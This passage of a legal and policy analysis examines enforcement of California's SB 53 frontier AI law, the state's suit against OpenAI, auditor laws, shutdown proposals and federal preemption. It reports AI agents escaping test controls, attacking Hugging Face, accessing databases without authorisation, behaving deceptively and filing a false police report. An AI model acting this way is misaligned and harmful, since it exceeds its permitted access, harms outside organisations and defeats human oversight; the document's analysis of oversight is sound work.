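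A company's decision also depends less on its revenue than on what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer's framework requires fourteen days of testing, and the developer will earn $2 million in profit per day from a new model. If it stops testing after nine days and releases the model five days early, it gains $10 million. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, it would be $9 million better off. If it had a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be $50 million to cancel the gain.

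The penalty is therefore a weak deterrent by itself. A lawsuit has other consequences, and the most important may be discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. A developer would have to hand over test results and internal messages that the Act does not require it to publish. Some of that material could become public at trial, although most civil cases settle first, and other people with claims against the company could ask for it too. Avoiding these disclosures might be worth far more to a developer than $1 million.

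The effect on a company's reputation is harder to assess. A finding that a company lied about a dangerous model could drive away customers and staff. A public accusation in February that OpenAI had broken its framework did not visibly slow the company's releases, but an accusation is weaker than a court's finding. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published technical findings, commissioned an outside report and strengthened its safeguards, though it faced no known claim under the Act. Companies evidently respond to pressures other than this penalty, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of its response was due to fear for its reputation.

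Compensation for victims could be much larger than any penalty. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry might be able to cover. This potential liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent a disaster but a much weaker reason to file accurate reports on time, because a missing report may injure nobody. Deterrence is therefore weakest for the paperwork that makes up most of the Act.

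A higher penalty cap would help, but so would a better chance of detecting violations. In the example above, even with a $10 million cap, the developer would still benefit from violating the law unless it was certain to be caught.

### How a case could begin

Outsiders can detect some violations. If a large developer releases a frontier model without a transparency report, anyone can see that the report is missing, though the developer may dispute that the model is above the compute threshold. Outsiders can also compare the developer's framework with the system card for a new model, as the critics of GPT-5.3-Codex did.

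The Attorney General would learn of other violations only through an insider or an accident. A covered employee might call the Attorney General's hotline about a skipped test, or Cal OES might pass on an incident report whose dates show that the company waited six weeks to report it. The victim of an attack might also learn something the developer had not disclosed.

The Attorney General's power to investigate developers comes from laws older than SB 53, which gives him no right to inspect them or demand their records. The Government Code lets heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, investigate matters within their department's jurisdiction and subpoena documents and testimony, even before there is a lawsuit. If a company objects or answers only in part, the Attorney General has to ask a court to order compliance. A company that defies the order risks being held in contempt.

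The Act does not require the Attorney General to warn the developer or give it time to correct a violation before suing. Section 22757.15 provides only for a penalty, so the Attorney General needs another law to obtain an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The Attorney General can also settle, and the developer could then promise things that a court could not order under that section, such as regular outside tests.

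### The Unfair Competition Law

A business practice violates the Unfair Competition Law if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, whether or not the victim is a competitor.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, an unlawful practice is one that violates some other law. California courts let plaintiffs "borrow" almost any statute to show this, so a breach of the Act probably counts. If a large developer published no framework, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million under the Act and also seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law ordering the company to publish one.

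No court appears to have decided whether a violation of the Act can be the basis for an unfair competition claim. The Act reserves for the Attorney General only "a civil penalty described in this section", not every lawsuit about a violation, and it does not say that the penalty is the only remedy. SB 53's closing provisions add that it does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". California courts have also allowed unfair competition claims based on statutes that do not themselves let private people sue. A developer would object, with some force, that allowing such claims here would undo the Legislature's choices to cap the penalty, let only the Attorney General seek it, and spare smaller companies.

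If borrowing is allowed, the Attorney General has some means of enforcing the duties of smaller frontier developers. The Attorney General could seek up to $2,500 per violation from the lab with $40 million in revenue, and a court could order the lab to report its incident. The $2,500 penalty is trivial, but if the lab intentionally disobeyed the order, it could owe up to $6,000 more for each day it did so.

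A practice is fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. This is wider than the Act's ban on misleading statements, which covers only certain subjects and exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For example, a developer might reasonably and in good faith advertise that it monitors its test environments at all times, when the monitoring has failed. That statement would not violate the Act, but it could still violate the Unfair Competition Law.

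"Unfair" is the vaguest of the three terms. Under one common test, courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, so the state can challenge a practice that no specific rule forbids.

### Public nuisance

A nuisance is, roughly, something that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property or enjoyment of life. It is a public nuisance if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a blocked road or a factory that fouls a town's air. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the danger.

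Officials have also used this law against whole industries. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The case shows that a business practice can be a public nuisance. However, the paint was already in many homes, whereas much of the danger from AI testing comes from attacks that have not happened.

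These laws also differ in who may use them.

| Claim | Who may sue | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty under the Act | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation, from large frontier developers only |
| Unfair competition, public suit | Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers | Up to $2,500 per violation; injunction; return of money or property |
| Unfair competition, private suit | Anyone who lost money or property because of the practice | Injunction; return of money or property; no penalty or damages |
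| Public nuisance | Authorised public officials; private people with a special injury of their own | Abatement; damages for the specially injured |

The main obstacle for private plaintiffs who want to base a claim on a violation of the Act is the requirement to show a loss. Hugging Face presumably spent money responding to the July attack. If OpenAI's framework had promised safeguards that would have stopped the attack, and OpenAI had not applied them, Hugging Face could connect its loss to that breach. If OpenAI had failed to send Cal OES a required report afterwards, Hugging Face could not connect its loss to that failure, because it had already spent the money.

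### The suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company would provide information about the incident and its response, according to IBTimes UK.

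Bonta sued on 16 November in the San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later. His office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), accusing OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

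The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* covers much more than the attack, beginning with how OpenAI tested its models. It alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, although it knew that the models could behave deceptively and destructively. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control. But the complaint alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

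The state also describes incidents discovered later, including unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. IBTimes UK reports that one involved non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The state cites these incidents, and the at least 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged, as signs of a continuing danger.

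The state also argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public with its claims about robust monitoring and secure test environments, because the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of the incidents. According to NPR, the state also alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

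The relief Bonta seeks is mostly meant to change how OpenAI operates. IBTimes UK lists injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, disgorgement (giving up profits from the misconduct), and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. NPR calls the money "damages", which compensate a victim for a loss, but the complaint's title refers to equitable relief and civil penalties, which go to the public.

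The maximum penalty again depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators found during the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $88 million. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person, the maximum would be $5 billion. A judge could award far less, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would also apply. Still, the older law's small penalty per violation could add up to more than the Act's $1 million.

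The Associated Press reports that OpenAI's main reply is that the state is singling out one company for an industry-wide problem. Pusateri added that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since July, including a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that he also cited OpenAI's notices to affected organisations.

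These replies do not yet answer the legal claims. Other developers' failures would not excuse misleading statements by OpenAI, and improvements after July would not undo earlier violations, though they might persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary. On the nuisance claim, OpenAI could argue that its agents disrupted a handful of organisations rather than a considerable number of people. The state responds that unsafe tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. The nuisance claim is probably the less settled of the two. The claim about misleading statements looks more conventional, but it depends on what OpenAI promised and what its records show.

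No court had ruled on either claim by late November. The allegations remain unproven, although OpenAI has acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face and many of the other incidents. In his 22 November newsletter, Bonta repeated his accusations, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

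### Whether the suit uses the Act

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite the Act. The state requests the $2,500 penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, so on its face the suit does not seek the Act's penalty.

The caption alone does not show whether the state borrows the Act to argue that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, because a plaintiff does not have to list every borrowed law there. Press accounts by CBS News, the L.A. Times and others describe only the older laws. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies resembles the Act's fourth ground, but that ground covers only a company's frontier AI framework. The state uses the allegation in the introduction to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were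 misleading.

Bonta's choice of claims shows that California could act on the attack without the Act. For these claims, he does not have to prove that OpenAI's models exceeded the compute threshold, that the attack was a critical safety incident or that anyone faced a catastrophic risk. Cal OES's opinion that OpenAI did not have to report the attack is therefore not a defence. Full compliance with the Act would not be a defence either, because the Act leaves duties under other laws in place. The older laws also allow courts to order changes, which the Act's penalty section does not.

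Plaintiffs leave out possible claims for many reasons and can often add them later, so the lack of a claim under the Act doesn't show that Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with it. Without such a claim, this case may end without a court interpreting the Act's definitions or deciding how to count violations.

As of late November 2026, almost eleven months after the Act's duties began, the Attorney General does not appear to have sought or obtained any penalties under it.

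### Suits by nonprofits and other states

Four nonprofits, with the Irreplaceable Education Fund as lead plaintiff, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, four days before the state's suit. They sued under the Unfair Competition Law, citing incidents such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The only remedy they seek is an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, which is far more than the Act could require.

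The nonprofits first have to show that the companies' practices cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That theory is plausible because in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna after diverting staff time to respond to Aetna's policy, as long as that work was not just preparation for the lawsuit. The nonprofits would still have to link their spending to each company's conduct.

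The remedy is the harder part of the groups' case. A judge can readily order a company to stop making a misleading claim or to isolate its test environments. But before ordering a company to stop developing advanced AI, a judge would have to weigh the technology's risks and benefits for society, and many judges would leave that decision to legislators. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its own unsafe products as inevitable.

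Other states are also using general laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Harm to individual users would rarely count as a catastrophic risk under California's Act, but liability for it could cost OpenAI much more than the Act's penalty.

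## Who checks what developers report

The Attorney General can penalise only the violations he learns about, and the Act does not require anyone to look for them. A large frontier developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not have to hire any. Lawmakers removed the bill's only audit requirement, which would have started in 2030. No state agency has a routine right to test a model, read a developer's test logs or visit its offices.

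The remaining checks are that the public can read the published documents, employees can report problems, Cal OES reviews confidential filings, and the Attorney General can investigate. Suppose a large developer reports that novices using its new model were no better at planning how to make a virus than novices without it, but does not mention that the novices had only twenty minutes with the model.

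Readers of the report would see the result but not the time limit. Researchers could repeat the trial after the release, but the public version of the model may refuse most questions about viruses, so they would learn little about its underlying ability. Cal OES has no duty to review transparency reports, and the Attorney General would need a reason to suspect this trial before he subpoenaed its records. Outsiders would probably discover the omission only if an employee told him about it.

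### The criticism that nobody can verify compliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. Its main objection is that the Act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

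The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this criticism. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework largely because OpenAI had disclosed in its system card that it had not applied a safeguard. A company that skipped the same safeguard without disclosing it would have been much harder to catch.

ARI also objects that a developer has no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on sale. That is slightly too strong, because a large developer must withdraw the model if its framework promises to do so in that situation.

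ARI quotes the study that Newsom commissioned, in which Bommasani and colleagues warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". They cited the tobacco industry, which distorted the public's understanding of smoking despite the available evidence, and concluded that companies' claims needed independent verification.

### The case for starting with disclosure

The main reply is that disclosure gives lawmakers evidence, whereas an early mandate could write a poor test into law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make the same argument for developer-written rules. For example, if the state had required every model to score below a certain level on one set of virology questions, developers could have trained their models to do badly on those questions without making the models any safer. The Legislature would then have had to pass another bill to replace the test.

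They do not think disclosure is enough in the long run. They write that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all the research that produces better AI. ARI wants verification too, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much the state should require now.

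The case for waiting to require detailed tests is convincing, but the case for waiting to check whether companies did what they reported is much weaker. An auditor could list the promises in a company's framework, compare them with its records and report any broken ones. The state would not have to choose a test, and the auditor's task would change little as models improved. Unverified disclosures are also weaker evidence for later rules. If companies tend to leave out their worst results, lawmakers will underestimate the danger.

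Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with an interest in these rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led Newsom's 2025 study, now works at Anthropic; Michael Chen works at Cal OES; and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, works at OpenAI. Their new jobs do not weaken the report's argument. According to the report, they finished their work on it before they moved.

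### The two auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading. A developer can still comply with the Act without an audit.

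AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit", which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public state register may offer or conduct such audits. They must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months.

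The rule on moving in the other direction, from auditor to company, is weaker. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company days after signing a favourable report.

SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher, optional status as an **independent verification organisation**. The state's Government Operations Agency will grant it to auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending the status, for example after a serious conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but SB 813 does not require it to publish its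 findings about a particular model.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A register of AI auditors | State designation of expert verifiers |
| Does an auditor have to take part? | Yes, to conduct covered audits from 2029 | No |
| Does a developer have to get an audit? | No | No |
| Deadline in the statute | 1 January 2029 for the register | 1 January 2028 for the criteria |
| Deadline under Newsom's September order | 1 December 2027 | 1 May 2027 |

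An outsider who checks whether a developer followed its framework is clearly conducting a covered audit, because the Act requires the developer to comply with the framework. An outsider who only measures how well a model can hack is testing the model rather than the company's controls, and may not need to register. Much of the outside testing that developers describe in their system cards is of this kind.

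SB 813 gives companies a reason to pay for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through that law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. It could help the developer show that it was careful, or help the victim show that the developer ignored a fault the auditor had found. The rule probably would not affect a penalty case under the Act over a missing report, because such a case need not allege harm.

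BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected to SB 813 as premature. It argued that lawmakers should decide "whether and where independent verification is necessary" before regulating the organisations that might do it. BSA also warned that the law could favour particular methods before the field had matured and create an expectation that companies need a state-designated verifier, even where other checks would work better.

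The warning about methods is reasonable, although SB 813 lets applicants propose their own methods and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The argument about timing is weaker. If the state made audits compulsory before deciding who was qualified to do them, companies would have to choose auditors without an official standard, or the audits would be delayed.

### Who pays the auditor

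Auditors depend on the companies they assess for both access and income. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, pointed out that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

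SB 813 allows verifiers to accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still hope for another contract. An auditor that earns half its income from one developer, for example, knows that a harsh report could lose it next year's work, even though this year's fee is fixed. The agency must consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgement, so it could refuse to designate one that depended so heavily on a single client.

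### The November recommendations

Newsom's September order, which commissioned the expert recommendations, also brought forward the deadlines for both auditor laws. According to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Government Operations Agency had to consider placing verifiers inside every large frontier developer to check frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. It also had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the vetoed SB 1047 had included such a switch.

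*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the agency's 85-page report, makes recommendations on developers' duties and new state powers. All of these recommendations would need legislation.

| Subject | The Act now | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own frameworks | The state sets a minimum that companies must meet |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed verifiers test models during training, development and deployment |
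| Choice of auditor | The developer's | The state considers assigning auditors |
| Emergencies | No power to stop a model | Officials can order an immediate shutdown |
| AI that develops AI | No specific rule | Developers disclose the computing they use for it; the state can limit it |
| Employee protection | Covered employees only | Extends to contractors and former employees |

It is not entirely clear which companies would have to meet the minimum standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "all AI companies". *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News), relaying a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, limits the standards to major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to settle this, since a rule for every AI company would reach far beyond the Act.

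The licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. In the virus trial example, a verifier with access to the records could notice the twenty-minute limit without a tip from an employee. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. If officials also assigned verifiers to developers, a developer could no longer reward a lenient verifier with more work. But the officials would need to know enough about AI testing to choose well.

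Officials could order an **emergency shutdown** if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News, the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. For example, if a model used by hospitals were attacking outside networks through one tool, ordering the developer to disable that tool might be enough. They would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and Cal OES would investigate afterwards.

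The power to order a shutdown would help only if officials learned of a danger in time. Neither that power nor the proposed 48-hour deadline for incident reports would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI says it learned of only days later. A shutdown order would also do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The scope of the proposed limits on AI that develops AI depends on how lawmakers define the practice. The Governor's Office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". Under that definition, a company could let a model do nearly all the research and avoid the limit by having an engineer approve each step. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as allowing limits on using AI to design AI. If lawmakers wrote it that way, they would have to decide whether it covered an engineer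 who uses a chatbot to fix a few lines of training code.

The report deals only with catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination or lost jobs. Its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms. Cuéllar said Anthropic was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but CalMatters does not quote him endorsing the shutdown power or the limits on AI research.

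### The planned December order

Newsom wants these changes before he leaves office in January. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, he said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. On 1 December he said he would issue another executive order the following week to let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" on laws that have not yet passed. Under that order, an agency could draft licensing forms or plan hiring, but only a statute could make a developer accept an audit or obey a shutdown command.

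Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations but did not name them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions a bill by Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development and one by Senator Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and supports independent verification and shutdown authority.

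Newsom would prefer a special session, but Becerra is more likely to call it because the new Legislature does not meet until 7 December. CalMatters reports that a law passed in such a session could take effect immediately, but the state constitution generally requires an urgency clause for that, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Without that clause, the law would take effect on the 91st day after the special session ended.

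## Federal law and constitutional limits

Valid federal law overrides state law, which limits both the Act and any bill that comes out of the November recommendations. Under SB 53's closing provisions, the Act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", according to the text on GovBuddy. "To the extent" means that a court should treat only the part that conflicts with federal law as preempted, or displaced.

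The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. Suppose the military buys a special version of a frontier model under a contract that forbids the developer to reveal that the version exists. Supplying the model counts as deploying it, so the Act would require a public transparency report. The developer cannot obey both, so the contract prevails for that version, but the developer must still publish a report for the version it sells to the public. If the contract only required the military's consent before publication, a strict conflict would arise only if the military refused. The clause does not require the secrecy to be necessary, so an agency and a willing developer could agree to more secrecy than national security needs.

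The Act itself overrides local rules adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not require OpenAI to send its pathogen tests to the city's health department, but it could still apply a general fire code to OpenAI's offices or enforce a rule on biased hiring software.

### The federal substitute for incident reports

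The Act lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, in these steps:

1. Cal OES identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California.
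2. Cal OES may designate the document by adopting a regulation. It does not have to.
3. A developer that wants to use the document declares this to Cal OES.
4. From then on, meeting the federal standards counts as complying with section 22757.13, the Act's incident-reporting section.
5. Failing to meet them violates the Act.
6. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, as it must if the document no longer qualifies.

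Suppose Cal OES designates a federal guidance document with a 72-hour deadline, and a developer that has declared it will follow the document reports an incident on the fifth day. The developer has violated the Act, although the report would have been on time under California's ordinary 15-day rule. Following the guidance lets the developer file one report instead of two, but it also makes the guidance binding on the developer in California, even if it is voluntary everywhere else.

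The federal substitute does not affect frameworks, transparency reports or summaries of internal-use risk, which a different section of the Act covers. It could, however, leave Cal OES with less information about incidents. The agency's yearly report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the report might show none even if developers reported several to the federal government that year.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated anything, and it has had few federal measures to choose from. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation on 2 December. According to CSIS, a federal order from June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

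### A statute from Congress

Congress could override most or all of the Act and has considered doing so several times. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

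The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reports, third-party audits and transparency about risk. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She has not released the full text.

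| Part of SB 53 | July version | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports | Barred, if "new" covers existing state laws | Survive if more protective |
| Incident reports | Barred, on the same condition | Survive if more protective |
| Protection for employees | Probably survives, as it is outside the three subjects | Probably survives |
| Suits under general laws, like the one against OpenAI | Survive under an exception for generally applicable law | Probably survive |

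The word "new" could mean duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would leave SB 53 unaffected, or it could mean any duty that the federal law does not contain.

A federal minimum standard raises a different problem, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. If the federal rule required reports within 72 hours but only after a death, and California allowed 15 days but also covered deception that harmed nobody, each would be stricter in one respect. Comparing the laws provision by provision would keep both California's wider definition and the federal deadline, while comparing them as a whole could eliminate one of these.

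Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for one national standard because differing state rules are costly, particularly for small businesses. His argument applies only weakly to SB 53, which covers only companies able to train enormous models. These companies can often satisfy several states by following the strictest rule. For example, a company that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's deadline. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects even to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI," as he told the panel that Keith covered.

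No preemption bill had become law by the start of December. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan may advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broad preemption therefore looks unlikely in the next Congress. A federal floor may not pass quickly either, because overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

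### What an executive order can do

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant.

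The order did not repeal SB 53 or suspend any duty under it. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. Under the Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution itself, treaties and federal laws, and a president cannot make a statute alone. An order or agency regulation can displace state law if Congress has delegated that power, but Congress has not given the president a general power to cancel state AI laws. Bonta can therefore continue enforcing the Act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, likewise wrote that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws.

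Federal agencies face a similar limit. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right about Colorado's act, which originally targeted discrimination by AI systems, its theory fits SB 53 poorly because SB 53 does not regulate how a model treats job applicants or borrowers.

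Political pressure has been more effective than the order's legal force, at least against bills that have not passed. Fiefia's Utah bill closely resembled SB 53, with the same compute threshold, a $500 million revenue test and a 15-day reporting deadline. In February a White House office called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

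In an order of 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order does not require changes to earlier presidential actions, so it leaves the December order as it was.

### The Justice Department's lawsuits

A lawsuit can stop the state from enforcing the Act only if a judge finds that the Act probably violates the Constitution or a federal law. The Justice Department announced its litigation task force on 9 January 2026. An October memorandum merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

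The group now does more than challenge state laws. The memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, emphasises the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The new task force also coordinates the Justice Department's "affirmative civil litigation", meaning suits that the department starts, so it can still sue a state.

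Colorado is the main example so far. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act before it was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The Justice Department also sued. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The suits may have contributed to that decision, but they set no precedent the department could use against California.

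No one appears to have filed a suit against SB 53 by early December. In its public reply to Bonta's suit, as quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI raised no constitutional objection, though a company may save such arguments for court. Bonta's suit rests on older laws, so OpenAI has little occasion to challenge the Act in that case.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to publish its views on a controversial subject, namely how likely its product is to help cause a catastrophe.

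The outcome of a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on how strictly a court reviews the law. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising, a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts have since applied that test to many product disclosures. If a law compels opinions or speech that is not commercial, the state usually must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it often loses.

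The closest ruling on an AI law concerns AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data covering 12 categories of information (Goodwin, 2026). xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague (AI Law Wiki, *XAI v Bonta*).

In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling did not finally decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional. A company might do better if it could identify a specific sentence it had to publish and a specific secret that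 sentence would reveal.

xAI appealed. Swift (2026) described the case in July as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. xAI compares the required information to the formula for Coca-Cola, and the law's supporters compare it to a list of ingredients. The advocacy group behind CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected an opinion before the end of 2026. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling could endanger other disclosure laws too.

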